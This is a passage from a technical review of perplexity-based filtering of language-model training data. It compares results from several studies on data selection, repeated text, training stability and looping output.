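A page of random digits can score as slightly more fluent than human prose. If the tokenizer treats each digit as one token, a model that predicts another digit each time and gives each of the ten a probability of 0.1 has a perplexity of 10 on the page. GPT-2 Large gave human writing a perplexity of 12.38 in Holtzman and colleagues' test. The digits would also pass a filter that keeps the middle band of perplexity scores.

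Tokenizers can also lower the perplexity of noisy text. Many split a character that is missing from their vocabulary into bytes, which makes three tokens for most Chinese characters. If a model gives a character a probability of one in a million, the perplexity is a million for a single token but 100 per token when the character is split into three. Merging garbled characters into one token can also lower perplexity. Seo and colleagues found that GPT-2's vocabulary includes tokens made up entirely of garbled characters, left over from broken pages in the data used to build the tokenizer. A long run of the same corruption then becomes one token repeated many times, which a neural model quickly learns to predict.

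Noise can therefore pass as good text without repeating any sentences. Seo and colleagues inspected the most extreme documents that perplexity flagged and their own measures did not. These looked like well-formed sentences with a normal mix of words, but many were meaningless. The team concludes that perplexity is good at catching subtle irregularities in otherwise normal text, but may miss noise that is entirely unlike the training data. Their examples are too few to test whether perplexity misses such noise, though the digits and garbled characters suggest how it could.

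Scores for odd documents may also depend more on the choice of reference model. In the C4 appendix, the server log's percentile changed by more than 40 points between the smallest and largest models and the reference list's by almost 50, while the Amiga page's changed by less than two. So few documents are only weak evidence, but a developer could easily check by scoring a sample with two models and reading the pages whose scores differ most.

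### How common the repetition error is

Lucy and colleagues come closest to counting repetitive pages. They applied the Gopher rules to their sample of one page per website, and the rules on repetition flagged 13.4% of the pages. A page breaks one of these rules if, for example, more than 30% of its lines are duplicates, or if repeated ten-word passages make up more than 10% of its characters.

That is the share of pages on which a perplexity filter could make the repetition error. The share on which it does will be lower, because some pages that break the rules, such as a catalog that repeats "add to cart", are not worthless, and because some filters discard the lowest-perplexity band, which is where extreme repetition falls. The sample could also understate the problem, because it includes only sites with an "about" page and counts each site once, even if the site has a million pages from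 one template.

The repetitive pages came disproportionately from the same kinds of site that the Wikipedia perplexity filter rejected:

| Topic of the website | Pages that broke a repetition rule | Pages in the highest tenth by perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Women's fashion | 25% | 24% |
| Online shops | 24% | 23% |
| Furniture and jewelry | 23% | 20% |
| Consumer products | 20% | 21% |
| Industrial equipment | 17% | 21% |
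| All pages | 13.4% | 10% |

If the same pages account for both columns, the 5-gram filter removed repetitive text more often than it favored it. This would make sense, because product lists look little like Wikipedia and repetition barely changes a 5-gram score. The table doesn't show that a neural model would also remove repetitive text more often than favor it.

The error has been mostly hidden in experiments with neural filters because the data had already been cleaned. Marion and colleagues removed repetitive documents before scoring, and Sachdeva and colleagues used C4, which had already been through several heuristic filters.

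The rules would catch most of the simple cases. The nonsense sentence that slipped into the middle band after three copies would break the ten-word rule if it was reasonably long, because almost all of the text is repeated. Looser repetition is more likely to get through. The plumber's advertisement mostly repeats phrases of two to five words and changes the text around them, and it survived C4's cleaning. In practice, a neural perplexity filter probably makes most of its repetition errors on pages like this.

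Earlier cleaning also hides the opposite error, the rejection of good pages. C4's developers dropped any page containing a word on a block list. By Deas and colleagues' count, this removed about 8% of all documents but 37% of those their classifier labeled as AAL. A perplexity filter run on C4 therefore has fewer such pages left to reject and will appear less biased than it would on raw text.

It would be simple to measure how often a perplexity filter keeps repetitive pages. One could score a sample of raw pages with a neural reference model, then find what share of the pages that break a repetition rule fall in the perplexity band the filter keeps. Lucy and colleagues came close by running repetition rules and a perplexity filter on the same pages, but they reported the results of each by topic and used a 5-gram model for perplexity.

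## How models trained on perplexity-filtered text perform

A filter that keeps some bad pages and rejects some good ones can still produce a better model if the text it keeps is better on average. Researchers test this by training one model on filtered text and another on unfiltered text, then comparing them on downstream benchmarks. Their results range from clear gains to worse performance than training on randomly selected text.

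### A small model choosing text for larger ones

Ankner and colleagues (2024, published at ICLR 2025) trained a 125-million-parameter reference model on 26 billion tokens and used it to select training text for models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. They trained each final model on about 20 tokens per parameter, which earlier work found to be close to optimal for a fixed amount of computation. They ran every experiment twice.

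The experiments used two corpora with very different contents. The Pile combines 22 sources, including scientific papers, legal text and code, and only about 16% of it is general web text. Dolma, an open corpus of three trillion tokens, has seven sources, and 81% of it comes from Common Crawl. Both had already been through some rule-based cleaning.

The benchmark was a set of 33 question-answering tasks in five groups. Ankner and colleagues rescaled each score so that random guessing gets 0 and a perfect model gets 100. For example, a model that answers 40% of four-choice questions correctly scores 100 × (40 − 25)/(100 − 25) = 20. They then averaged the scores of the five groups.

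To choose a band, they trained 1-billion-parameter models on half of each corpus:

| Text kept | The Pile | Dolma |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 13.73 | 13.84 |
| Low band | 9.56 | 12.96 |
| Middle band | 13.50 | 15.35 |
| High band | 15.62 | 14.52 |

The low band was the worst choice on both corpora, as in Marion and colleagues' experiments. The high band was best on the Pile, and the middle band was best on Dolma. Using Dolma's best setting on the Pile would have given slightly worse results than no filter.

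The share of text kept mattered less than the perplexity range it came from. On the Pile, models trained on the top 25% scored 15.74, about the same as those trained on the top half, while models trained on 75% scored 14.28. On Dolma, models trained on the middle half scored best, and those trained on 25% or 75% scored about half a point lower. All of these models beat the ones trained on unfiltered text.

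Ankner and colleagues then trained the 3-billion-parameter models on the best band for each corpus, at a selection rate of 50%. The table gives the change in score compared with no filtering.

| Task group | Pile, 1B | Pile, 3B | Dolma, 1B | Dolma, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World knowledge | +2.67 | +3.98 | +1.50 | +0.63 |
| Commonsense reasoning | +2.44 | +3.15 | +0.71 | +2.19 |
| Language understanding | +5.09 | +4.24 | +3.01 | +2.23 |
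| Symbolic problem solving | −0.17 | −1.97 | −0.14 | −1.10 |
| Reading comprehension | −0.53 | +0.79 | +2.46 | −1.01 |
| Average | +1.89 | +2.04 | +1.51 | +0.59 |

The gains for the smaller models are probably a little too high, because Ankner and colleagues chose the band and selection rate using the same 33 tasks they used to measure the gains. The larger models are a fairer test because those settings were already fixed. For them, the gain on the Pile held up, but the gain on Dolma fell by more than half.

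Held-out perplexity got worse at the same time. For the 1-billion-parameter models, it rose from 7.83 to 8.51 on the Pile and from 13.53 to 14.33 on Dolma.

Filtering also shortened training. On the Pile, the filtered 3-billion-parameter model matched the unfiltered one's final score in 31% fewer steps, and the smaller model did so in 24% fewer. On Dolma, the reductions were 12% for the larger model and 22% for the smaller.

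These figures leave out the computation used to train the reference model and score the text. Researchers often estimate training computation as six operations per parameter per token, and scoring takes about a third of that because it only runs the model forward. By this estimate, filtering added about 5% to the computation needed to train a 3-billion-parameter model, well below the savings. For the smaller model it added roughly 15% to 25%, which would cancel most or all of the savings unless the developer reused the scores for other training runs.

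### What the filter removed from the Pile

The filter nearly doubled the shares of the Pile's two main web sources, Pile-CC and OpenWebText2. It cut the shares of PubMed Central (medical papers), arXiv (scientific preprints) and GitHub (code) each to a third or less of their original size.

These changes show roughly how much of each source the filter kept. A filter that keeps half of a corpus can at most double a source's share, and only by keeping all of that source. The high band must therefore have kept nearly all the text from the two web sources. By the same arithmetic, the filter must have discarded at least five sixths of the medical papers, preprints and code.

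On the Pile, the filter mainly replaced papers and code with web text and did little to separate good web pages from bad ones. The gain of about two points may come mostly from this change of mixture, which a developer could make without computing any perplexities. Training a model on randomly chosen text with the same mixture of sources would test this, but Ankner and colleagues did not do so.

Papers and code probably got low perplexity because the reference model had trained on a random part of the Pile, which contains a lot of both. Code is also full of brackets, indentation and recurring names that a neural model can copy from earlier in the file. The Pile's perplexity distribution has several peaks, as one would expect if each kind of source had its own typical score, while Dolma's has a single symmetric peak. In a corpus with several peaks, the middle band contains whichever sources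 score near the median.

The main visible decline was in symbolic problem solving, which covers arithmetic, logic puzzles, bracket matching and simple algorithms. The filtered models scored lower on these tasks in all four comparisons. At 1 billion parameters, the differences are small enough to be noise, since the score moved between about 3.3 and 3.8 with no clear trend as the selection rate changed. The drop from 4.88 to 2.91 at 3 billion parameters on the Pile is harder to dismiss as noise, because the model lost 40% of its margin over guessing.

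The benchmark scores could understate the drop in ability, because none of the 33 tasks involves writing a program and only one, PubMedQA, is about medical research. Filtering could remove most of the code from a model's training data without lowering its score much. Ankner and colleagues leave the effect on tasks related to the removed sources to future work.

### Longer training and repeated text

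Many developers now train models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. Ankner and colleagues expected filtering to help more with longer training, because the model would train on more of the better text. They tested this by training the smaller models on 130 billion tokens, five times as many as before.

The gain on the Pile stayed about the same, going from 1.89 points to 1.74, while on Dolma it fell from 1.51 to 0.84. The filtered models were still better, but their advantage did not grow with longer training. Mohri and colleagues' results for other kinds of filter are consistent with this.

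Without filtering, training for five times as long raised the Pile score by about 3.4 points. Filtering raised it by 1.89 points, a little over half as much, with a small fraction of the computation.

Filtering is harder to justify when text is scarce. If a developer has exactly as many tokens as the training run needs and discards half, the model has to go through the rest twice. Ankner and colleagues varied the amount of available text so that the unfiltered model made between half a pass and eight passes over it. Filtering helped as long as the unfiltered model made no more than two passes, and the filtered model therefore no more than four. Beyond four passes, models gained little from further repetition, whether or not the text had been filtered.

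### Keeping the text most like Wikipedia

In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues studied what developers should do when they run out of text, including whether to filter less. They scored C4 and OSCAR, a noisier web corpus, with the ROOTS project's Wikipedia-trained KenLM model and kept part of each corpus based on perplexity percentiles.

The researchers trained 2.8-billion-parameter models on 55 billion tokens and 4.2-billion-parameter models on 84 billion tokens, repeating the filtered text when it ran short. For example, the lowest-perplexity quarter of C4 had 44 billion tokens, so the larger model trained on it almost twice. The score is a rescaled average over 19 language tasks, each with zero to five worked examples in the prompt.

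| Text kept | C4, 2.8B | C4, 4.2B | OSCAR, 2.8B | OSCAR, 4.2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 20.9 ± 0.4 | 22.2 ± 1.4 | 19.4 ± 0.5 | 21.4 ± 0.5 |
| Lowest quarter by perplexity | 21.0 | 25.3 | 20.1 | 23.3 |
| Lowest half | 21.3 | 24.7 | not tested | not tested |
| Middle half | not tested | 24.0 | not tested | not tested |

The unfiltered scores are averages over five models with different random seeds, with the standard error after the ± sign, while the filtered scores have no standard error. Muennighoff and colleagues conclude that perplexity filtering helped at both sizes on OSCAR but only at the larger size on C4, and they recommend it mainly for noisy corpora.

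The evidence for this is weak. The largest gain, 3.1 points, was on C4, the cleaner corpus. The gain on OSCAR at the smaller size was 0.7 points, not much more than one standard error. The differences between the lowest quarter, lowest half and middle half of C4 are also small enough to come from a change of random seed.

Their deduplication results are better evidence that noise matters. They removed every document that shared a passage of 100 characters with another. On OSCAR this raised the score from 19.4 to 21.2 for the smaller model and from 21.4 to 22.8 for the larger, even though the smaller model had only 9 billion tokens left and trained on them about six times. On C4 it lowered the scores by 1.8 and 1.7 points. The full set of ROOTS filters made little difference on OSCAR, with scores of 19.1 and 22.0.

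The averages also combine gains on some tasks with losses on others. Keeping the lowest-perplexity quarter raised the score on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, by 2.8 to 7.7 points in all four comparisons. It lowered the score on PIQA, which tests practical knowledge of everyday objects, by 0.6 to 4.5 points in all four. This would make sense if Wikipedia-like pages explain science well but rarely describe how to do household tasks.

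Code in the training data may also affect performance. C4 had been filtered to remove code, while OSCAR contains some. On bAbI, a reasoning test that requires tracking changing facts, models trained on C4 scored zero. Replacing 10% of C4 with Python code raised the larger model's score to 12.5. On OSCAR, perplexity filtering lowered the bAbI score from 15.5 to 14.5 for the smaller model and from 19.3 to 17.2 for the larger. A filter trained on Wikipedia may have removed some of OSCAR's code, although Muennighoff and colleagues did not check this.

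### Perplexity compared with other selectors

These studies compare filtered text with unfiltered text, but developers also have to choose between perplexity and other quality scores. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark for such comparisons, in which researchers change the training data but keep the model and training settings fixed. It also introduced the DCLM-Baseline dataset.

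DataComp-LM applied seven filters separately to web text that had already been through extraction, rule-based filtering and deduplication, then trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on 28.8 billion tokens from each result. Its main score, CORE, averages 22 tasks, again with 0 for guessing and 100 for perfect answers. A broader score averages 53 tasks.

| Filter | CORE | All 53 tasks |
|---|---|---|
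| Rules and deduplication only | 27.5 | 14.6 |
| Pages from sites with high PageRank, a measure of how well linked a site is | 26.1 | 12.9 |
| Removal of documents with similar meaning | 27.1 | 13.8 |
| Classifier using text embeddings | 27.2 | 14.0 |
| Ask-LLM | 28.6 | 14.3 |
| Low perplexity | 29.0 | 15.0 |
| Average of the model's top-k scores | 29.2 | 14.7 |
| fastText classifier | 30.2 | 15.4 |

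Adding perplexity filtering to the rules raised the CORE score by 1.5 points, a little more than half the gain from the best classifier. The top-k method, which measures how confident a language model is that the right word is among a few plausible choices, did about as well as perplexity filtering. Li and colleagues could not study the variation between training runs in much depth, so gaps of a few tenths of a point may not mean much.

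Perplexity filtering also did slightly better than Ask-LLM, although Sachdeva and colleagues had found it much worse. The reference models probably explain part of the difference. Sachdeva and colleagues used models trained on C4, the corpus they were filtering. Li and colleagues used a 154-million-parameter transformer trained on Wikipedia, books and scientific papers. Their filter mixes the two families because it uses a neural model to measure resemblance to trusted text.

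The fastText classifier counts words and pairs of words. Its advantage came largely from its examples of good text. Half of these came from OpenHermes 2.5, a synthetic collection of instructions and answers, and half were questions and top-rated answers from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". The negative examples were random web pages.

In another experiment, Li and colleagues trained versions of the classifier on different positive examples and tested them with models of 6.9 billion parameters. The version trained on instructions and Reddit answers led to a CORE score of 41.0. The version trained on Wikipedia led to 35.7, which was lower than the 38.3 scored by a model trained without any classifier. They did not try a perplexity filter whose reference model had trained on instructions and answers, so their comparison can't separate the effect of using a classifier from the effect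 of choosing better examples.

The classifier's preferences may also suit the benchmark. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) points out that the classifier's positive examples are mostly question-and-answer text rather than encyclopedic or book-like prose. Seo and colleagues trained a classifier on the same kinds of example, and it gave many well-formed, informative documents a 0% chance of being high quality. They suspect it had learned to treat the news article format as a sign of low quality. Many of the CORE tasks are questions, so question-and-answer text may have helped for reasons that have little to do with general quality.

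### A corpus that is already well filtered

When Meng and colleagues applied similar filters to ClimbMix, a curated corpus, the classifier's advantage disappeared. The middle band had done worse than random selection on this corpus by held-out loss. They also measured CORE. The scores here are averages over three training runs.

| Parameters in final model | Random selection | Middle band | Classifier |
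|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 10.4 | 9.3 | 10.4 |
| 286 million | 14.0 | 14.5 | 13.6 |
| 537 million | 20.5 | 19.3 | 20.1 |
| 897 million | 23.6 | 22.8 | 22.5 |
| 1.3 billion | 26.1 | 25.4 | 24.7 |

The middle band beat random selection at only one size, and the classifier never clearly did. Scores for the same method varied by as much as a point between runs, so a single row is weak evidence, but neither filter showed a consistent benefit. The classifier scored lower than the perplexity filter at the two largest sizes and had the highest held-out loss of the three methods at every size.

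Meng and colleagues chose the middle band because Ankner and colleagues recommend it for corpora that are already filtered. Ankner and colleagues based that advice on Dolma, which is cleaner than raw web text but much less selective than ClimbMix.

Perplexity may still provide some useful information about ClimbMix documents, despite the poor result. In Meng and colleagues' main experiment, AI agents wrote programs to select documents, then revised them based on how well a small model trained on the selected documents performed. In one test, an agent given only each document's perplexity found a program that achieved a held-out loss of 0.9504 bits per byte, compared with 0.9518 for random selection. The improvement is only about 0.15%, but it suggests that the poor result came partly from the rule of keeping only documents in a narrow band around the median perplexity.

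The best programs combined perplexity with other features and kept between a third and half of their documents at random. The largest model trained on one of these selections scored 27.3 on CORE, against 26.1 for random selection. Meng and colleagues report that their gains on CORE were not statistically significant.

### Code models

Source code provides a different kind of test, because researchers can measure how useful an individual file is for a programming task. Xing, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Influence-Based Pretraining Data Selection*, trained a model of about 1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of code. They then took 20,000 new samples, 2,000 in each of ten languages, and calculated an influence score for each:

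influence = loss on the task before training on the sample − loss after one training step on it

A positive score means that the sample helped. Xing and colleagues measured loss on model answers to seven programming benchmarks. To check the scores, they continued training the model on the half of the samples with the highest influence and, separately, on the half with the lowest. The model trained on the high-influence half did better on most of the benchmarks.

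They then compared each sample's perplexity with its influence. Most samples had a perplexity below 4, far lower than usual for web text. For several tasks, average influence fell and then rose as perplexity increased, so samples in the middle of the range were the least useful. DS-1000, a set of data science problems, showed the reverse pattern. For MBPP, a set of short Python problems, influence rose steadily with perplexity.

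All these trends were weak. The average influence of the groups ranged from about −0.0004 to 0, while the influence of individual samples typically varied by more than that within a single language. Two samples with the same perplexity could therefore differ more in usefulness than the averages of two groups. Xing and colleagues also had GPT-4o grade the educational value of each sample, but the grades were no better than perplexity at identifying useful samples.

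A fixed score does badly partly because a sample's usefulness changes as the model learns. Xing and colleagues ranked the samples by influence at several points in training. The ranking after 20 billion tokens correlated at 0.56 with the ranking after 40 billion, but at only 0.26 with the ranking after 100 billion. Usefulness also depended on the task, and samples that helped with DS-1000 tended to hurt on HumanEval, a set of function-writing problems. A filter that gives each file one score before training can't account for either effect.

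Xing and colleagues did not train a model on perplexity-filtered code, so the study doesn't show that such a model would do worse than one trained on random files. Influence after a single step is also a noisy measure of what a file contributes over a whole training run. But the results give no reason to expect that the perplexity band that works best for web text will also work best for code.

### Why the results disagree

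The studies disagree partly because "low perplexity" means different things under different reference models. Their scores are on different scales, so only the direction of each effect is comparable.

| Study | Corpus filtered | Training text of the reference model | Effect of keeping low-perplexity text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ankner and colleagues | The Pile and Dolma | The same corpus | Worse than no filter |
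| Sachdeva and colleagues | C4 | C4 | Worse than random selection |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | C4 and OSCAR | Openings of Wikipedia articles | Same or better |
| Li and colleagues | Cleaned Common Crawl | Wikipedia, books and papers | Better |

A reference model trained on the corpus itself gives low perplexity scores to common boilerplate, while one trained on edited text gives them to pages that read like edited text. Marion and colleagues' small Wikipedia-trained model is an exception among models trained on edited text because the middle band of its scores worked best, but their measure of success put the low band at a disadvantage.

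The effect of perplexity filtering also depends on how clean the corpus already is. Filtering raised CORE scores for models trained on rule-cleaned Common Crawl but not for those trained on ClimbMix. Cleaner corpora don't always gain less, though, since Muennighoff and colleagues saw their largest gain on C4, which is cleaner than OSCAR.

The measured gain also depends on the benchmark. Ankner and colleagues gave symbolic problem solving a weight of 20% in their average. With their scores for the 3-billion-parameter models, the gain would disappear if that weight were about 61% for the Pile or about 48% for Dolma. Few general benchmarks weight it so heavily, but a developer building a model for programming or mathematics might. That developer would also want tests that cover what the filter removed.

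No formula in these studies predicts the best band for a new corpus, so a developer has to test several on small models. Li and colleagues found such tests fairly reliable. Across ten ways of preparing data, the scores of models with 1.4 billion parameters had a correlation of 0.96 with those of models with 6.9 billion. Small models may show whether a band helps more reliably than how much it helps, as the shrinking gain on Dolma showed.

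Li and colleagues found that models trained on their filtered web text were weak in code and mathematics, so they added separate datasets of code and mathematical text for their largest training run.

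## What repetitive noise does to a model trained on it

Filter comparisons can show whether a selection of text produces a better model, but not how much harm repetitive text does, because a filter also changes the mix of subjects and the amount of text. To measure that harm, researchers have to control how much repetition a model trains on and test separately whether it wastes computation, teaches the model to write in loops, or lowers its scores on downstream benchmarks.

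### Three kinds of repetition

"Repeated data" can mean three things. A single document can repeat itself, and this is the kind that a neural perplexity filter tends to misclassify as good text. A corpus can also contain many copies of one document. A reference model scores each copy separately, so the copies do not make one another look more predictable. Developers who run short of text can also train for several epochs, or passes over the whole corpus.

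Developers treat repetition within a document very differently from repetition of whole documents. *OLMoE* (2024), which describes an open model, reports removing every document with a sequence of 32 or more repeated n-grams. The developers then trained on the remaining text for 1.3 epochs, deliberately repeating about a third of it.

Muennighoff and colleagues found that training on the same text for up to about four epochs was almost as good as training on fresh text. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) compares the loss after several epochs with the loss expected if every token had been new. Repeated tokens still helped the model, but they also caused overfitting, and the resulting loss penalty grew faster than linearly as models got larger relative to the amount of unique text.

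Repeating good text can even be better than adding worse text. In *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, Fang, Pouransari and colleagues repeated heavily filtered text until it matched the size of a loosely filtered corpus. According to Mohri and colleagues, the repeated text could give the better model when computation was limited.

### Documents that occur many times

Many copies of a few documents can do much more damage. Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, trained models of up to about a billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each. In the main experiment, 90% of the tokens came from text the model saw once, and the other 10% came from a small pool of documents it saw many times. They kept this 10% share fixed and varied the size of the pool, from about 1% of the tokens repeated 10 times to 0.01% repeated 1,000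 times.

An 800-million-parameter model did worst when a pool equal to 0.1% of the training tokens was repeated 100 times. Its loss on held-out text was then almost as high as that of a 340-million-parameter model. Repeating a larger pool a few times or a tiny pool thousands of times did much less damage.

Hernandez and colleagues suggest an explanation using rough numbers. An 800-million-parameter model has a loss of about 2.0 nats per token, and one half that size has a loss of about 2.2. Suppose a tenth of the training text is repeated, and the larger model memorizes it perfectly but becomes as bad as the smaller one on everything else. Its average training loss is then 0.9 × 2.2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.98, slightly below 2.0, so lowering the loss favors memorization even though the model gets worse at new text. A large pool repeated a few times should do less damage because it is too hard to memorize,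 and so should a tiny pool because memorizing it takes up little of the model's capacity. This fits the observation that the damage peaked at about the point where the loss on the repeated text approached zero.

Repeated training data damaged the models' ability to copy much more than their performance on ordinary text. Hernandez and colleagues measured copying by the loss on the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, repeated 11 times. When 3% of the training tokens were repeats, at the most damaging repeat count, some models copied as badly as models a third their size. Their loss on ordinary held-out text matched that of models 1.15 times smaller. A score for induction heads, the components that copy from earlier text, fell to the level of a model about 1.5 times smaller.

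One-layer models show the effect on single words. In a paragraph that repeats the word "Potters", the model trained on unique text gave "ters" a probability above 97% after "Pot" in the last three appearances. The model trained on repeated text gave it less than 4%.

Copying also lowers the perplexity of repeated text, so that text scores well on a perplexity filter. But in two-layer models at the peak of the damage, the loss on the repeated paragraph did not fall as the number of copies grew. A reference model trained on badly deduplicated text might therefore be less likely to give a repetitive page a low perplexity, although its scores would also be less reliable for all other text.

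These models all trained on 100 billion tokens, so the small ones had far more text per parameter than developers normally use. In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with the number of tokens scaled to the model's size, usually 20 per parameter. They trained models of six sizes, from 34 million to 344 million parameters, on a deduplicated corpus of educational web pages, and again took 10% of the tokens from a repeated pool.

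At the worst repeat counts, held-out loss rose by 1.0% to 4.2%. These increases matter because lowering a model's loss by a few percent takes a lot of extra computation. The worst 344-million-parameter run reached the loss that a run without repetition would reach with 67% of the computation, so about a third of its computation was wasted. For the 34-million-parameter model, 19% was wasted.

If the copies had been useless but harmless, they would have wasted only their share of the tokens, about 10%. The rest of the waste is damage to what the model learned from the unique text. Chudnovsky and colleagues treat the percentages as rough because they come from a curve fitted to only six runs.

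The most damaging number of copies fell from about 1,400 for the smallest model to 155 for the largest. The paper's formula, 2.31 × 10¹⁰ divided by the number of parameters to the power 0.96, gives about eight copies for a model with 7 billion parameters, which is twenty times larger than any model in the study. For a model with 100 billion parameters, it gives less than one copy, which is impossible, so the formula must fail somewhere between those two sizes.

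In both studies the repeated documents were as good as the rest, so the results measure the effect of extra copies, not of bad text. They are more relevant to deduplication than to perplexity filtering. However, a filter that keeps low-perplexity text could make the repetition problem worse, because widely copied boilerplate tends to have low perplexity.

### Repetition inside a document

There is less evidence about pages that repeat themselves. The most direct comes from *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), a report on another open model in the same family. While training an earlier model, the developers had seen sudden spikes in the loss and, more often, in the gradient, which determines how far each training step changes the parameters. The spikes became more frequent as models got larger and could eventually make training fail.

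The developers found many long sequences of repeated n-grams in the batches where spikes occurred. But a sequence that caused a spike in a large model might not do so in a smaller one, or in the same model after they reshuffled the data. They removed documents with 32 or more repeats of any sequence of 1 to 13 tokens, and made the training program ignore the loss on any repeated sequences that remained. In their comparison, ignoring the loss on these sequences eliminated many of the spikes but not all, and it didn't stop a separate problem, the slow growth of the gradient during training.

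This shows that repetitive pages can make training less stable. It doesn't show how much they would harm the finished model, because the developers changed several other things to fix the instability.

The likely waste of computation is easier to estimate. When the invented nonsense sentence from earlier is repeated 25 times, its loss falls to 0.1 nats per token by the fourth copy. The last 22 copies make up 88% of the document's tokens. They take as much computation as any other tokens, but the model learns almost nothing from them. If such tokens make up 5% of a corpus, training on them wastes about 5% of the run's computation.

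Duplicate documents did damage out of proportion to their share of the tokens because the model used its capacity to memorize them. A model gains less from memorizing a line that it can copy from a few lines earlier, so the damage from repetition within a document may be closer to proportional. This is inferred from how copying works, and none of these studies tests it. The inference also fails when thousands of pages share a spam template, because the template is then duplicated across documents.

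Aoyama and colleagues found that induction heads form only when pairs of tokens recur often enough, so some repetition within documents is useful. Ordinary documents already provide this repetition.

### Repetitive training text and looping output

A model can have a good loss on held-out text and still get stuck in loops when it writes. In *Repetition In Repetition Out*, Li and colleagues tested whether these loops come from repetition in the training text. They measured repetition as the share of a text's two-word sequences that already appeared earlier in it. For example, "the cat sat the cat ran" has five two-word sequences, and only the second "the cat" is a repeat, so its score is 20%.

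Researchers took five datasets (Wikipedia, general web pages, court opinions, medical papers and scientific preprints) and sorted the passages in each by repetition score. They then split each dataset into six parts with equal numbers of words and trained a GPT-2 model on each part. Within each dataset, models trained on more repetitive parts wrote more repetitive text, and the output had over ten times as much repetition as the training data.

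Sorting text by repetition may also sort it by subject or style, so this is only a correlation. To test the cause, Li and colleagues trained on whole datasets but blocked the model's attention to 60% of the repeated word sequences, chosen at random. They called this repetition dropout. As a control, they blocked attention to the same number of random words. The results for the Wikipedia dataset, with each model always choosing the most probable next word, were:

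| Training method | Repeated two-word sequences in the output | Perplexity on held-out text |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 47.05% | 21.98 |
| Attention to random words blocked | 38.33% | 23.50 |
| Attention to repeated words blocked | 9.78% | 28.26 |
| Human text | 3.56% | – |

The pattern was the same for court opinions and web pages. Blocking attention to repeated words also raised held-out perplexity by 29%, so the model had been using the repetition to predict normal text. Of 300 cases of repetition the team examined in the Wikipedia text, nearly half were grammatical, about a quarter were words tied to the subject, and another quarter were fixed expressions like "pair of".

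The experiment therefore shows that models learn to loop partly by learning to reuse words in good prose. It is weaker evidence about repetitive noise, because these curated datasets mostly lack it. Removing spam from a corpus would leave most of the repetition that Li and colleagues studied.

Loops became much less common as Meta's OPT models grew to 6.7 billion parameters, but the 66-billion-parameter model still produced many. Fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on a set of instructions and answers with little repetition lowered its repetition score from 47.79% to 15.08%. Fine-tuning it on instructions made from Wikipedia text, which were about twice as repetitive, raised the score to 54.10%.

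Later work suggests that repetitive data is not the only cause. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested models that write out long chains of reasoning on problems from a high school mathematics contest, and counted a response as looping if any 30-token sequence appeared at least 20 times. When it always chose the most probable token, the 32-billion-parameter QwQ model looped in 4% of responses. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on QwQ's output looped in 30%.

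The small model can't have learned this much looping from a teacher that rarely loops. Pipis and colleagues attribute the looping to errors in learning. Suppose the correct next step appears 70% of the time in the training text and a return to an earlier step appears 30% of the time. If the small model can't tell the correct step from four wrong ones, it splits the 70% evenly among the five, giving each 14%. Going back, at 30%, is then the most probable choice, so a model that always picks the most probable step goes back every time. They showed this in small models trained on an artificial path-finding task, which is much simpler than real reasoning.

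Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, measured how often 17 existing models end up repeating one token forever. Each model started from 96 random pairs of tokens and repeatedly generated its most probable next token given only the last two. The 160-million-parameter Pythia model ended up repeating one token from 43% of the starting pairs, compared with 5% for the 125-million-parameter GPT-Neo, although both had trained on the Pile. The rate was 46% for another Pythia model and 43% for its counterpart trained on a deduplicated Pile.

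This is a weak test of the effect of data. The deduplicated corpus was smaller, so the model trained on it saw it about one and a half times. For most models, the effect also disappears when the test uses more context. Vera Zúñiga points out that such a comparison can't refute an experiment that changed the training data. But it suggests that the same text can make one kind of model loop and not another.

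Loops remain a practical problem. *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026) describes the usual remedy, which is to lower the probability of tokens that have already appeared in the text. The penalty also applies to line breaks and speaker labels that should recur, so users have to choose between loops and damaged formatting.

### Large models trained on unfiltered text

The strongest evidence that models can tolerate bad text comes from Mohri and colleagues' *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, in which larger models eventually did better on raw Common Crawl than on any of five filtered versions of the same 670-million-token sample. The filters ranged from loose to very strict:

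| Filter | Share of tokens kept |
|---|---|
| At least two common English words, such as "the" | 50.4% |
| Gopher's rules against repetition | 45.3% |
| English pages only | 28.2% |
| RefinedWeb, which combines these three with similar rules | 13% |
| DCLM-Baseline, which adds deduplication and a quality classifier | 2.1% |

The experiments used models of 15 million to 1 billion parameters and measured their average loss on three cleaner corpora. With little training compute, the raw sample was the worst choice of training data. For the 15-million-parameter model, it seemed unlikely ever to match the first four filtered versions, however long the training.

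At every level of computation, at least two other versions gave a lower loss than the one with only repetitive pages removed. This comparison is the closest the study comes to measuring the harm from repetitive pages, but the rules removed more than half of the tokens, and some of that text was probably useful.

Mohri and colleagues then added two kinds of artificial noise to the raw sample. One was documents made from 10,000 invented words, each a random string of three to eight letters. The other was extra web pages with their words shuffled. The noise made small models worse, but larger ones did almost as well as the model trained on the raw sample alone, and sometimes better. At 330 million parameters, every mixture with shuffled pages eventually did better than the raw sample alone, except the one with eight times as much shuffled text as normal text.

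They suggest that shuffled pages help because related words, such as "France" and "Paris", still appear together. A large model may also be able to process junk with parts of the network that don't interfere with those it uses for good text. However, the model trained with shuffled pages predicted the first word of a document worse than a model trained without them, because it can't yet tell whether the page is shuffled.

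None of the artificial junk was repetitive, and a perplexity filter with an upper limit would probably remove it anyway. The raw sample contained real repetitive pages, and the large models did well despite them, but nobody varied the number of repetitive pages.

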